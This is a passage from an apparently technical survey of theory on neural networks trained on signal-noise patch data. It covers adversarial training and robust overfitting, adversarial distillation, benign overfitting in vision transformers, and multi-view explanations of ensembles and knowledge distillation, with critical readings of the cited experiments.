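2. Once it relies on that feature, the perturbation removes it completely, because ε = 1.2 exceeds the feature's strength of 1, and the feature stops growing. The same limit reduces the robust feature only from 2 to 0.8. Its growth rate falls from 8 to 0.8³, or about 0.5, but stays above zero, so the network eventually relies on it.

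In the simulation, clean test accuracy was perfect and robust accuracy was zero before about epoch 150. Robust accuracy then began to rise.

The first phase probably depends on the unusual attack. PGD normally uses most of the allowed perturbation from the start, so it might erase the weak features before the network learns them. The paper leaves multi-step attacks to future work.

The theorem for adversarial training also seems too strong. It guarantees robustness against every perturbation within the limit, including one that adds a weak copy of another class's robust feature to every patch. With the simulation's numbers, a network that used only robust features would then receive the correct feature at strength 0.8 in one patch and the wrong one at 1.2 in all 16. The paper's assumption that weak features are dense makes this attack possible in general. The two-phase argument is sound for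 attacks that only weaken the correct class's features, as the perturbations used in training do.

The paper made two altered versions of three real-image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Each image in the first version reproduced a standard network's internal representation of the original, and each image in the second reproduced an adversarially trained network's representation. During standard training, new networks became much better at classifying the first version than the second. Adversarial training improved accuracy on the second version and limited it on the first. These results agree with the theory, but the experiment is partly circular because it defines non-robust features as whatever a standard network responds to.

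### Robust overfitting as memorisation

The model above includes a sturdy feature that the network can rely on under attack. Li and Li study the case where the noise patches are the only alternative to the signal. They use the usual signal and noise patches, with a signal longer than the noise. During training, the adversary can change only the signal patch, but it can remove almost all of the signal. The training loss combines the losses on clean and perturbed examples.

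Suppose ‖μ‖ = 10, the adversary can remove 9.9 of it, and the network cubes its responses. Training then has three phases:

1. The network learns the signal until it fits the clean examples.
2. Signal learning almost stops, because the signal left in a perturbed example has length 0.1 and, as with the weak examples in the momentum model, produces almost no gradient.
3. The loss on perturbed examples is still high, and their noise patches are intact. The network memorises this noise until it fits the perturbed examples as well.

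Li and Li prove that clean test error and robust training error both approach zero, while robust test error is at least about one half. The learned signal is strong enough to classify a new clean input. But perturbing a new input removes almost all of its signal, and the input does not contain the noise memorised in training.

The growth rates derived earlier indicate how much signal the adversary has to remove. Let r be the share of the signal that remains. When the network has fitted the clean examples, its inner product with the unit signal direction is about 1/‖μ‖. Leaving out constants, the signal then needs a time of 1/(r³‖μ‖²) to fit the perturbed examples too, while memorising the noise takes n/(σ_0‖ξ‖³). The signal wins if

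r³ > σ_0‖ξ‖³ / (n‖μ‖²)

For n = 20, σ_0 = 0.01 and signal and noise of length 10, this gives r > 0.17. The network therefore memorises noise, by this rough calculation, only if the adversary can remove more than about five sixths of the signal. Smaller starting weights favour learning the signal, because the noise must grow from its starting value while the signal is already ahead.

Li and Li's simulation used these sizes, with 100 dimensions. The network fitted all clean and perturbed training examples, and its test accuracy was 98.5% on clean inputs and 17.5% on perturbed ones. However, the perturbation limit was 10, equal to the length of the signal, so the adversary could erase the signal completely and no classifier could have had a robust accuracy above 50%. The simulation therefore shows the memorisation, but not that adversarial training missed a robust solution.

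Li and Li also argue that memorisation needs fewer parameters than true robustness. A network can use an ordinary classifier everywhere except within distance ε of a training example, where it returns that example's stored label. For n training examples with D dimensions, this requires only about n·D extra parameters. For the hardest data distributions, a classifier that is robust on new inputs needs a number of parameters exponential in D.

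Their measurements on real images test this second argument. Making a wide ResNet ten times as wide raised its robust training accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.19% to 99.57%. On MNIST, small convolutional networks worked under standard training, but after adversarial training they gave every image the same label. Larger networks fitted over 99% of the perturbed training images. The gap between robust training and test accuracy stayed large at first as networks grew, and narrowed only in the largest ones. These results show that fitting perturbed images takes many parameters, but they don't show whether the networks used those parameters to memorise noise.

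The theory also does not explain why robust overfitting typically starts soon after a cut in the learning rate, because it assumes a constant learning rate. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) treats training as a game between network and attacker, and attributes the decline in robust test accuracy to an imbalance between them that appears most clearly after a sudden cut. *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) attributes the later decline to the rising curvature of the loss. Rice and colleagues also found robust overfitting with smoother learning-rate schedules, so a sudden cut is not necessary, and memorisation could still explain the overfitting.

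### When adversarial training overfits benignly

Other theorems show that a network can fit perturbed training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new inputs. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, proved that linear classifiers achieve near-optimal clean and robust test error under moderate perturbations. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, object that the earlier paper does not show that the trained classifier has a small robust training error, so its result may not describe overfitting.

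Wang and colleagues close that gap for two-layer networks. Like Frei and colleagues, they put signal and noise in the same vector and allow a small share of wrong labels. They assume that the dimension exceeds both n² and n‖μ‖² by constant factors, with extra terms that depend on the size of the perturbation. They prove that the robust training loss approaches zero and that, for small enough perturbations, the robust test error is close to the share of wrong labels.

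Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extend the analysis to a simplified vision transformer, a network whose attention layer computes weighted averages of the patches and learns the weights. One of the M patches contains a signal, μ₊ for positive and μ₋ for negative examples. The two signals are perpendicular and equally long, and all labels are correct. The adversary can move every patch by a distance of up to ε. The theorem has two cases:

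| Perturbation limit ε | Condition on the data | What attention does |
|---|---|---|
| Below ‖μ‖ divided by a logarithmic factor | n·SNR² above a constant | Learns to favour the signal patch, much as in standard training |
| Above that, up to a constant times ‖μ‖ | n·SNR² above a constant divided by the target training loss | Stays nearly uniform, so the network acts like a linear model and takes M times as many steps |

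In both cases, robust test error is at most

exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − ε/‖μ‖)²) = exp(−C·(‖μ‖ − ε)²/σ_p²)

for some constant C. The bound depends on how much longer the signal is than the perturbation, compared with the noise in one direction.

The paper also proves that every classifier has a robust error of at least 25% once ε reaches ‖μ‖, but the real limit is stricter. Because μ₊ and μ₋ are perpendicular, their midpoint is only ‖μ‖/√2, or about 0.71‖μ‖, from each. An adversary of that strength can make the two signal patches identical, so no classifier can do better than guessing. The constant in the second case must therefore be below 0.71.

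With uniform attention, the limit on the adversary's changes must be much smaller still. The network averages all M patches, so the changes add up. By a rough calculation, it can withstand a limit of at most ‖μ‖/(√2·M), which is about 4% of the signal's length for 16 patches. The theorem hides this dependence on M by treating M as a constant.

Zhang and colleagues tested the condition on synthetic data with 1,024 dimensions, 16 patches and 2 to 22 training examples (n), limiting perturbations to 5% of the signal's length. They trained each network until its loss fell below 0.01, then drew heatmaps of clean and robust test accuracy against n and SNR. In both cases, the border between high and low accuracy followed a curve of constant n·SNR². MNIST images with added noise gave a similar pattern.

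The heatmaps support the form of the condition more than the size of its threshold. At an SNR of 12, robustness improved only with enough training examples, although n·SNR² is already 288 for two examples. Either the constant is large or the experiment scaled the SNR differently from the theorem. Very small training sets also cause errors because two random examples have the same label half of the time.

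### Why a robust teacher can fail

Adversarial distillation trains a student network to match a robust teacher's predicted probabilities on perturbed inputs, instead of fixed labels. A more robust teacher often produces a less robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace this to training images that the student cannot learn robustly.

They looked for such images in CIFAR-10 by training 60 networks of each architecture, using six methods with ten random seeds each, and evaluating each network at its peak robust accuracy. All 60 MobileNet-V2 networks misclassified the same 8,979 of the 50,000 training images. The number was 5,217 for ResNet-18 and 1,559 for a much larger wide ResNet. Most of these images are therefore learnable in principle, but smaller networks cannot learn them robustly.

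In the theoretical model, most examples contain a learnable signal u, and a few contain a different signal v. The student's filters stay perpendicular to v throughout training, so the student cannot detect v. As in Li and Li, the training adversary changes only the signal patch, and the student cubes its responses. The signal must be strong enough that n·SNR³ exceeds 1 by logarithmic factors, which is the same scaling as in standard training.

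The student soon learns u and fits the learnable examples. On an example with v, its output is still near zero, so it gives each label a probability of about one half. What happens next depends on the target:

- With an ordinary label, or a teacher that is confident because it can detect v, the target probability is close to 1. The gap of one half keeps pushing the filters, and the student can close it only by memorising the example's noise.
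- With a teacher that cannot detect v either, the target is one half. The student already matches it, so the noise coefficients stay near their starting values.

Lee and Chung prove that robust test error approaches zero with the uncertain teacher and is at least about one half with the confident one, even on new inputs that contain u. Ordinary adversarial training likewise succeeds without unlearnable examples and fails with them. The theorem covers at most about log d such examples, but memorising one is enough to cause the failure. The test adversary can also change noise patches, by more than the noise's standard deviation, so it can put something close to the memorised noise into any new input and overpower the signal.

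Experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with this account. When Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of a set of learnable images with unlearnable ones, robust test accuracy fell for ResNet-18 networks trained on labels or by a confident teacher, but stayed stable for those trained by an uncertain teacher. They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods, using entropy to measure each teacher's uncertainty on the unlearnable images. The maximum entropy for ten classes is 2.3.

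| Average over five methods | Confident teacher (entropy 0.059) | Uncertain teacher (entropy 1.882) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 84.33% | 85.10% |
| Robust accuracy (AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks) | 40.68% | 50.59% |
| Fall in robust accuracy from its peak | 7.23 points | 0.53 points |

Across many public models, the teacher's entropy on unlearnable images predicted the student's robustness well, while the teacher's own robustness correlated negatively with it.

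These teachers differ in architecture and training as well as in confidence, and a teacher that is uncertain about hard images may give softer targets for all images. Self-distillation is a cleaner comparison because the teacher and student share an architecture. In self-distillation, a teacher saved at its peak reduced robust overfitting, while one saved at the end of training made it worse. A more direct test would be to soften one confident teacher's predictions only on the unlearnable images.

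### Which assumptions produce each result

In all the patch models, gradient descent stops learning a component once the adversary can erase it. The models lead to opposite conclusions about robustness because they are built on different assumptions about what remains in the data after that.

| Model | What remains for the network to learn from | Robust test error |
|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* | A strong feature that the adversary can only weaken | Low |
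| Zhang and colleagues | Most of the signal, in every example | Low |
| Li and Li | Almost no signal, but intact noise in every example | About one half or more |
| Lee and Chung, ordinary labels | A learnable signal in most examples, only noise in a few | About one half or more |

Li and Li's result requires a perturbation nearly as long as the signal, which is hard to reconcile with practice, where the usual limits are much smaller than the distance between images of different classes. That distance is only a loose guide to the length of the signal a network uses, but it suggests that a perturbation is unlikely to erase nearly all of the signal in a typical image. Lee and Chung's assumption is easier to defend, because it requires only that a few images lack a robust feature the network can learn, and their experiments found thousands of such images. It also explains why robust overfitting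 can occur at small perturbation limits, where the theorems on benign overfitting would predict success.

Benign overfitting with wrong labels is harder to explain this way. A network must also memorise noise to fit a flipped label, yet Wang and colleagues prove that robust test error can stay close to the share of wrong labels. A likely reason is that, in their high-dimensional setting, the whole perturbation is at most as long as the signal and much shorter than a noise vector, so the adversary cannot copy a memorised example into a new input. Lee and Chung instead limit the change in each coordinate, which allows a perturbation as long as the noise.

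Both explanations attribute fragility to the solution that gradient descent prefers rather than to a shortage of data, but they imply different effects of adversarial training. If fragility comes from dense mixtures, adversarial training should alter each filter only slightly. A network that is fragile because it has learned separate non-robust features must instead turn its filters towards new ones. Allen-Zhu and Li measured small changes in AlexNet and ResNet-34, which favours purification, at least when adversarial training starts from a standard network.

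## What does the model say about transformers?

A transformer weights the patches of each input separately. On signal-noise data, it can therefore avoid errors either by not responding to a noise patch or by giving that patch almost no weight. It can also memorise in two ways. In the simplest models, the outcome of standard training depends on n·SNR².

### How attention weighs the patches

The part of a transformer that computes these weights is the attention layer. Its query matrix W_Q and key matrix W_K give every pair of patches a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

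score(l, a) = ⟨W_Qᵀx_l, W_Kᵀx_a⟩

s(l, a) = exp(score(l, a)) / Σ_b exp(score(l, b))

With two patches, scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 88% and 12%, and scores of 5 and 0 give 99.3% and 0.7%. A third matrix, the value matrix, combines with the output layer into a single vector v, and each patch x_a has the value ⟨v, x_a⟩. For each patch l, the network averages the values of all patches, weighted by s(l, a). Its output is the mean of these averages.

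A convolutional network adds up its responses to the patches, so a strong response to one patch doesn't change its responses to the others. In a transformer, the attention weights have a fixed total, so more weight on one patch leaves less for the others.

### A threshold for vision transformers

*Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same data as Zhang and colleagues' later work on adversarial training. One of the M patches contains one of two perpendicular signals, but here one noise patch has noise 5√M times as strong as the rest. The network has one attention layer, and gradient descent trains its query, key and value matrices separately while the output layer stays fixed.

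Training has three stages when the signal is strong enough:

1. The attention weights start out nearly equal. The vector v begins to learn the signal, until the signal patch's value is at least 3M times as large as that of any noise patch.
2. The signal's value grows linearly with time, and attention shifts towards the signal patch. The network's outputs are still small, so the loss derivatives stay near 1/2.
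3. Attention on the training examples is almost entirely on the signal. The loss derivatives shrink, and the signal's value grows only logarithmically while the training loss falls to its target.

The second stage works because the weights and values reinforce each other. If a patch has weight s_a and value v_a, the derivative of the weighted average v̄ with respect to that patch's score is s_a·(v_a − v̄). On a positive example, a patch with an above-average value therefore gains weight while others lose it. The update to v along a patch is in turn proportional to that patch's weight. Zhang and colleagues found that strong perturbations in adversarial training can cancel this process.

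The first stage determines whether the signal or the noise benefits. With equal weights, the signal's value grows in proportion to n‖μ‖² and a training noise vector's value grows in proportion to σ_p²d, so their ratio is n·SNR². Jiang and colleagues prove that if n·SNR² is above a constant, both training and test loss become small. If it is below a constant, the network still fits the training data, but its test loss stays high.

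Attention may put less weight on the signal for a new input than in training, because the attention scores from fresh noise patches to the signal average zero. The network can still predict well, because v responds strongly to the signal and hardly at all to noise.

Jiang and colleagues tested the threshold with 16 patches, 1,024 dimensions, 2 to 20 training examples and SNRs from 0.16 to 15.6. They trained each network to a loss of 0.01. The border between test losses above and below 0.2 closely followed the curve n·SNR² = 1,000.

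The constant of 1,000 is large because the SNR here uses the weaker noise. The strong noise patch has 20 times the standard deviation, so measured against that patch the constant is 1,000/400 = 2.5. The proof is much looser, since its formula for the length of the first stage makes sense only if n·SNR² exceeds 1,500·M³, which is about 6 million for 16 patches. The proof also needs more than 10¹³ dimensions for 20 examples and this target loss, before including constants and logarithms.

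They also trained a transformer with two attention layers of four heads each (a head is one set of attention weights) on 3,000 to 8,400 MNIST digits with noisy borders. Test loss fell as the sample size and SNR rose, as the theory predicts, but the experiment does not test the form of the threshold.

### Comparison with convolutional networks

Setting q = 2 in the formula for convolutional networks with activation power q, n·SNR^q > 1, would give the attention condition, n·SNR^2 > 1. In convolutional networks with q > 2, longer vectors also benefit from a head start. A head start matters little in an attention layer because the values there grow at a constant rate at first.

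The table compares the signal lengths at which the conditions cross, for n = 100 and σ_p = 1, without constants:

| Network | Condition for generalising | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | n·d·SNR⁴ > 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| One attention layer | n·SNR² > 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Convolutional, q = 3 | n·SNR³ > 1 | 22 | 215 |

Jiang and colleagues point out that the transformer needs fewer examples than a convolutional network with q > 2 when the SNR is below 1. But it needs more examples than a convolutional network with ReLU. The ReLU theorem of Kou and colleagues requires n·SNR² to be below a constant, and the transformer theorem predicts a high test loss in that range. In the first column, the theorems favour the ReLU network for signal lengths between 3.2 and 10.

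The likely reason is that patches compete for the transformer's attention. When a transformer shifts its attention to the noise, it also cuts off the updates that would teach it the signal, whereas a ReLU network keeps learning the signal while it memorises noise. The comparison is not exact, because the two data models differ and the transformer theorem bounds test loss rather than the share of wrong predictions.

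### Fitting wrong labels through attention

In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) flip a small share of the labels, whereas Jiang and colleagues include no wrong labels. They also train a simpler network, in which a single vector p gives each patch x_a the score ⟨p, x_a⟩. Both p and v start at zero.

With a suitably chosen large step size and n·SNR² above a constant, two steps of gradient descent are enough for benign overfitting:

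1. The first step changes only v. The network now classifies the correctly labelled examples, but gets the flipped ones wrong.
2. The flipped examples have the largest loss derivatives, so the second step adds more of their noise to v. It also changes p, so that attention favours the signal in correctly labelled examples and the noise in flipped ones.

The network can treat the two groups differently because training has added the noise vectors of the flipped examples to p, which raises their attention scores. A new input contains fresh noise, whose score is not raised, so attention goes to the signal. In a simulation with 200 examples, 40,000 dimensions and 5% flipped labels, the network fitted all the labels after two steps and still generalised. With a smaller step size, this took about 150 steps.

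Magen and colleagues also study the solution with the largest margin. Among weights of limited length, this solution has the largest output in the correct direction on its worst-fitted training example. When inputs have two patches and n·SNR² is below a constant, it fits every training label but has an error of at least 1/16 on correctly labelled new inputs.

A rough calculation gives the threshold. Let v have length 1 and σ_p = 1, and ignore flipped labels. If attention selects the signal in every example, v must fit two perpendicular signals, and the margin is ‖μ‖/√2. If attention selects noise, v must fit n nearly perpendicular vectors of length √d, and the margin is √(d/n). The signal gives the larger margin when n·SNR² exceeds 2. In gradient descent simulations with 900 dimensions and five patches, the border between good and poor test accuracy was near n·SNR² = 2.1.

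### When only the attention weights can learn

In *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024), the vector v is fixed and already points in the right direction, so the network can fit a wrong label only by changing which patch it selects. Each input contains a patch with the true class's signal, a misleading patch with a weak copy of the other class's signal, and further patches with weak signals or none. All patches also contain noise. To fit an example with a flipped label, attention has to move to the misleading patch.

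This changes the outcome on both sides of the threshold. When n·SNR² is large, the network learns to select the true signal in every example and leaves the flipped examples misclassified. When n·SNR² is small, it fits the flipped examples too but, according to the theorem, eventually generalises as long as SNR² is still above about d^(−1/4).

This delay is another case of grokking, and it can be very long. The attention score of the signal grows in proportion to n·SNR²·log t, where t is the training time in suitable units, because softmax gradients shrink as attention concentrates on one patch. Reaching a score of about 1 therefore takes time of order exp(1/(n·SNR²)). Ignoring constants, that is about 150 units for n·SNR² = 0.2 and 22,000 for 0.1, whereas fitting the training examples takes no such exponential time.

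Sakamoto and Sato found all three kinds of outcome in simulations with 20 examples, eight patches and 20% flipped labels:

| Dimension | Signal length | n·SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.1 | 100% | 87% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 80% | 100% |

The runs do not show where the theorem's boundaries lie. With 20 examples, the predicted range for benign overfitting is empty unless the dimension exceeds about 160,000, and the run with benign overfitting had an n·SNR² above 1.

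In the same paper, Sakamoto and Sato include a rare test on text. They took pre-trained image and language transformers, reset the attention weights in the last layer, and trained only those weights with 10% of labels flipped. On MNIST, training loss was near zero and test accuracy rose from 88.5% with 20 examples to 91.4% with 1,000. On AG-news, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the network also fitted its training labels, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6% with more examples. More examples should help at a fixed SNR, so the simple threshold does not explain the news result. Nobody knows the SNR of such data. Training with correct labels for comparison would show how much of the fall the flipped labels caused.

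### Sign gradient descent on a transformer

Practitioners usually train transformers with Adam, so Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) study sign gradient descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, in *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent*. Their network has one attention layer and a fixed linear layer. Each input has two patches. As in the work on Adam and convolutional networks, the signal occupies one coordinate and the noise occupies many, but this model has no feature noise.

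The noise grows fastest at every stage. In the main simulation, the stages were:

1. Steps 0 to 2: v starts to memorise the training noise, while the query and key weights hardly change.
2. Steps 2 to 10: the query and key responses to each noise vector take on the same sign. A score is a sum of products of these responses, so two responses with equal signs reinforce each other. If the signs differ, both shrink until the smaller one crosses zero. Of 2,000 pairs of a neuron and a training example, 965 had opposite signs at the start and 33 at step 10.
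3. Steps 10 to 40: the noise responses, summed over all examples, determine the signs of the responses to the signal. The query and key responses to the signal get opposite signs, which lowers the score that a noise patch gives to the signal patch.
4. Steps 40 to 2,000: the weight that noise patches give to the signal falls rapidly to zero. Query and key responses that still have the "wrong" sign then reverse.

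By the end of training, attention in the training examples is almost entirely on the noise. The training loss falls exponentially because every step adds about the same amount to the outputs. Cutting the target loss from 0.01 to 0.0001 doubles the number of steps needed, whereas in Jiang and colleagues' theorem for gradient descent it multiplies the number by 100. The test loss stays at a constant level, so fast training does not imply good generalisation here.

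This theorem alone does not show that sign descent is worse than gradient descent. It assumes noise vectors at least n² times as long as the signal, up to a constant, which puts n·SNR² at about 1/n³ or less. By the threshold above, gradient descent should also fail at that level. High test loss can also occur without wrong predictions, and Li and colleagues note that the error rate depends on the scale of the starting weights. Without feature noise, nothing in the data pushes the signal's value towards the wrong sign.

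The evidence against sign descent comes from experiments. On MNIST with added noise, gradient descent had a lower test loss than sign descent at every noise level. Adam also did worse than gradient descent on the noisy images. On synthetic data, Adam went through stages similar to those of sign descent, except that its query responses to noise did not reverse at the end. The theorem covers only full-batch training, and small batches changed the result for convolutional networks.

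### Learning which patches belong together

In the models above, one patch is enough to identify the label y. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* (Jelassi, Sander and Li, 2022) uses data in which the positions of the patches also matter. It divides the positions in an image into fixed groups, which are not given to the network. In each example, one randomly chosen group has the signal y·w in all its patches, where w is a fixed vector. Patches outside that group sometimes contain w or −w at random, and these random copies outnumber the true ones. Every patch also contains Gaussian noise.

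Suppose there are four groups of four patches. The true group contains four +1s, and the other three groups contain two, two and one −1s, with zeros elsewhere. Adding up all the patches gives 4 − 5 = −1, which is the wrong label. Cubing each group's sum before adding gives 64 − 8 − 8 − 1 = 47, which has the correct sign. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a linear score of the patches has an error of at least 1/8, even with a non-linear function applied to it.

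The network uses attention weights that depend only on the patches' positions, followed by an activation such as a cube. Gradient descent first learns the direction w. The misleading copies then keep the loss high, so the attention weights between patches of the same group start to grow. Once these weights are large enough, the network can continue learning w and reach a low error. Gradient descent finds the groups even though another setting of the weights generalises without them.

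If a new task has the same groups of patches but a different signal, the network can keep its attention weights and learn the new signal from a number of examples that grows only as a power of log D, where D is the number of patches. A method without information about the groups needs a number that grows as a power of D.

Jelassi and colleagues shuffled blocks of pixels in CIFAR-100 images, using the same rearrangement for every image. When the blocks were small, this greatly reduced the accuracy of two convolutional networks but not of the vision transformer. The transformer's accuracy is weak evidence that it learned which patches were neighbours, because it has no built-in notion of neighbouring patches for the shuffle to disrupt. The position vectors it learned are better evidence. The similarities between them looked scattered, but undoing the shuffle revealed groups of neighbouring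 patches.

Position-only attention reached 68.9% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 71.9% for ordinary attention. But transformers do not always learn the groups. On purely Gaussian patches labelled by a convolutional network, a transformer reached a low test error without learning the groups.

### Weak signals in long inputs

Competition between patches for attention can also help. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) considers inputs of L patches that all contain noise. Positive examples also have a weak signal in a few random patches, like a small lesion in a medical scan. If the noise has standard deviation 1, a linear classifier needs a signal strength of order √L, because it also adds up the noise from every patch. Attention needs only slightly more than √(2·log L), which is roughly the largest value that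 noise reaches among L patches. For 1,000 patches, √L is about 32 and √(2·log L) is about 3.7.

The softmax is essential, because the requirement returned to order √L when Barnfield and colleagues replaced it with a function that weighs each patch separately.

These figures describe the best possible weights rather than the weights training finds. When the input length is fixed and the number of examples is proportional to the dimension, two gradient steps are enough to align the query with the signal, but badly chosen step sizes can make the query point away from it.

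### How simplified these transformers are

- Depth: every theorem here concerns a single attention layer with one head.
- Weight matrices: Jiang and colleagues and Li and colleagues train separate query, key and value matrices but fix the output layer. Magen and colleagues and Barnfield and colleagues replace the query and key matrices with one vector, and Sakamoto and Sato fix v.
- Number of patches: most of the theorems on gradient descent treat it as a constant, and Li and colleagues use two.
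- Position: only Jelassi and colleagues include it, and their attention weights ignore what the patches contain.

Text differs more from these models than images do. A word's meaning depends on the surrounding words and their order, whereas μ means the same thing wherever it appears. A language model also predicts the next word from a large vocabulary instead of giving each input one of two labels. The experiment on news articles avoids much of this problem because a pre-trained network had already turned the words into features.

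## What does the model say about ensembles, distillation and other ways of learning?

Averaging the outputs of several neural networks usually gives better predictions than any one of them, even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights. Allen-Zhu and Li introduced multi-view data to explain this. In their theory, each network learns only some of the useful features, and averaging several networks covers the features that any one of them misses. Other theorists have since used signal-noise data to study contrastive learning, federated learning and diffusion models.

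### Why the benefit of averaging is puzzling

Practitioners call an average of networks an ensemble. They can also train a single new network, the student, to reproduce the ensemble's outputs on the training examples, which is called knowledge distillation. In self-distillation, the teacher is one network with the same architecture as the student. Allen-Zhu and Li compared these methods on CIFAR-100:

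| Test accuracy | ResNet-34 | ResNet-28-2 |
|---|---|---|
| One network, average of ten | 71.66% | 76.38% |
| Ensemble of the ten | 76.85% | 81.13% |
| Ten networks added together and trained as one | 68.88% | 73.18% |
| Student of the ensemble | 73.74% | 79.03% |
| Student of one network | 73.14% | 78.12% |

Training the ten networks jointly gave lower accuracy than training one, so the ensemble's advantage does not come from its size. It also does not come from compensating for a few failed runs, because all the networks fitted the training data and their test accuracies had a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point.

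Networks in the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, whose features are fixed, behave differently from ordinary networks. For one such model on CIFAR-10, the best single network reached 69.15% accuracy, the ensemble 73.29% and joint training 74.71%, but distilling the ensemble gave only 68.82%. The ensemble does better because it has more features to choose from, and a single student cannot copy features it does not have. An ordinary student can copy much of what the ensemble has learned, so a single network can learn the additional features, and the theory has to explain why it does not learn them from the labels.

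### How a network misses half of the views

In the simplest example of multi-view data, the first class has features v₁ and v₂ and the second has v₃ and v₄. In each class, 80% of examples contain both features at full strength, 10% contain only the first and 10% only the second. Every example also contains one of the other class's features at a tenth of full strength. A car's headlight, for instance, may look a little like a cat's eye.

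Suppose a network's filters start out slightly better aligned with v₁ than with v₂. This difference grows during training until the network recognises the first class by v₁ alone. It then fits the 90% of that class's examples that contain v₁, and only the other 10% still push the filters towards v₂. These are too few for the network to learn v₂, so it memorises their noise instead and ends with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy.

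The feature v₂ appears in 90% of the class's examples. But once the network has learned v₁, only the examples without v₁ matter, so it learns v₂ as slowly as it learns the rare features in the work on data augmentation.

### The theorems on ensembles and distillation

The general model has k classes with two features each. Let s be the share of single-view examples, in which one of the class's two features is weak. Allen-Zhu and Li prove the following bounds for a two-layer convolutional network when k is large. In every case the network or ensemble also fits all the training examples.

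| | Test error | If s = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| One network | Between 0.49s and 0.51s | About 10% |
| Ensemble | At most 0.001s | At most 0.02% |
| Student of the ensemble | At most 0.001s | At most 0.02% |
| Student of one network | At most 0.26s | At most 5.2% |

A single network misses about half of the features, so it misclassifies about half of the single-view examples. If each network picks one of a class's two features at random, the probability that ten networks all miss a given feature is 1/1,024. The ensemble can still recognise a feature that most of its members missed, because those members respond only weakly to the example and hardly affect the average. The number of networks in the theorem grows as a power of log k.

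Distillation works because examples contain traces of other classes' features. When an example of the first class contains a trace of v₄, the ensemble, which has learned v₄, gives the second class a score of 0.1. A student that has learned only v₃ gives that class a score of 0. The student already labels the example correctly, but it can match the ensemble's scores only by learning v₄. If traces of v₃ and v₄ are equally common, half of the first class's examples push the student to learn v₄. With ordinary labels, this push comes mainly from the 10% of the second class's examples that contain v₄ alone.

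In the self-distillation theorem, a network first learns from the labels and then trains to match a second network that started from different random weights. On its own, each network learns about k of the 2k features. Together they cover about 1.5k, so the share of missed features falls from a half to a quarter. Self-distillation in effect combines an ensemble of two networks into one. This theorem also assumes that a class's two features are about equally strong.

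The parameters in the paper's main text make sense only if the number of classes, k, is extremely large. They set the strength of the weaker feature in a single-view example to about k^(−0.01). With 100 classes the strength is 0.95, so the example would in effect contain both features. The strength falls to one half only at about 10³⁰ classes. The appendix allows a wider range of parameters.

### Do real networks learn different views?

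Allen-Zhu and Li drew heatmaps for ten ResNet-34 networks and found that they relied on different parts of the same pictures of cars. They also used a middle layer of a trained network as the input for new networks. When they kept only an eighth of that layer's channels, the accuracy of a single ResNet-28-2 fell from 76.09% to 70.84%, while that of an ensemble fell only from 80.33% to 78.75%. Images therefore seem to contain several sufficient cues. But the networks in this experiment had to do without some cues, so it does not show that networks would ignore those cues if all were available.

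The model also predicts that averaging several students should add little if each has learned most of the views from its teacher. Ten ResNet-28-2 students of the same ensemble had a mean accuracy of 78.94% on CIFAR-100, and an ensemble of the ten reached 80.35%. The gain was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for networks trained on labels. The students also started from different random weights and had an equally non-convex problem to solve, so random initialisation and non-convexity alone do not produce the full benefit of averaging.

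### A challenge from repeated self-distillation

Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, tested whether the theory extends to several rounds. If a student combines its teacher's views with some of its own, then a student of that student should know even more, and accuracy should keep rising. They trained ResNet18 and VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 for three rounds, with and without strong data augmentation and with three different weightings of the true labels against the teacher's outputs. The table shows ResNet18 with a weight of 0.2 on the labels, averaged over three runs:

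| Test accuracy | First teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without augmentation | 95.57% | 95.80% | 95.58% | 95.62% |
| With augmentation | 97.15% | 97.24% | 97.39% | 97.44% |

The first round improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 settings, but the second improved it in only three. Accuracy rose in every round in only two settings.

The theory would predict shrinking gains, because the share of missed views would halve each round. After a first gain of 0.23 points, the next should be about 0.12, which is hard to detect with three runs. But in five of the six settings without augmentation, accuracy fell by about 0.2 points in the second round, which the theory does not predict.

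One possible reason is that the students added few views of their own. In the theorem, the student learns from labels before it sees the other network's outputs, whereas these students trained on both at once. Pham and colleagues also found that successive students' outputs became increasingly similar to their teachers'. Averaging the networks from successive rounds gave lower accuracy than averaging independently trained ones, as would be expected if the students mostly copied their teachers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against extending the theory to many rounds than against its account of one round.

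Another of their experiments partly supports the theory. The student improved as they increased the number of networks in the teacher ensemble from two to nine, but it never matched the ensemble, and they count this against the multi-view explanation. The theorem does give the student and the ensemble the same error bound, but it describes an idealised case, and the student also fell short of the ensemble in the CIFAR-100 results above.

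Pham and colleagues suggest instead that self-distillation finds flatter minima, where the loss changes little around the final weights. On CIFAR-10, first-round students were flatter than their teachers. But flatness does not track accuracy well in their results. ResNet18 students were flatter than a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, but without augmentation they were less accurate (at most 95.84%, against 96.25%). On SVHN, the first-round student was more accurate than its teacher (95.94% against 95.23%) but slightly less flat.

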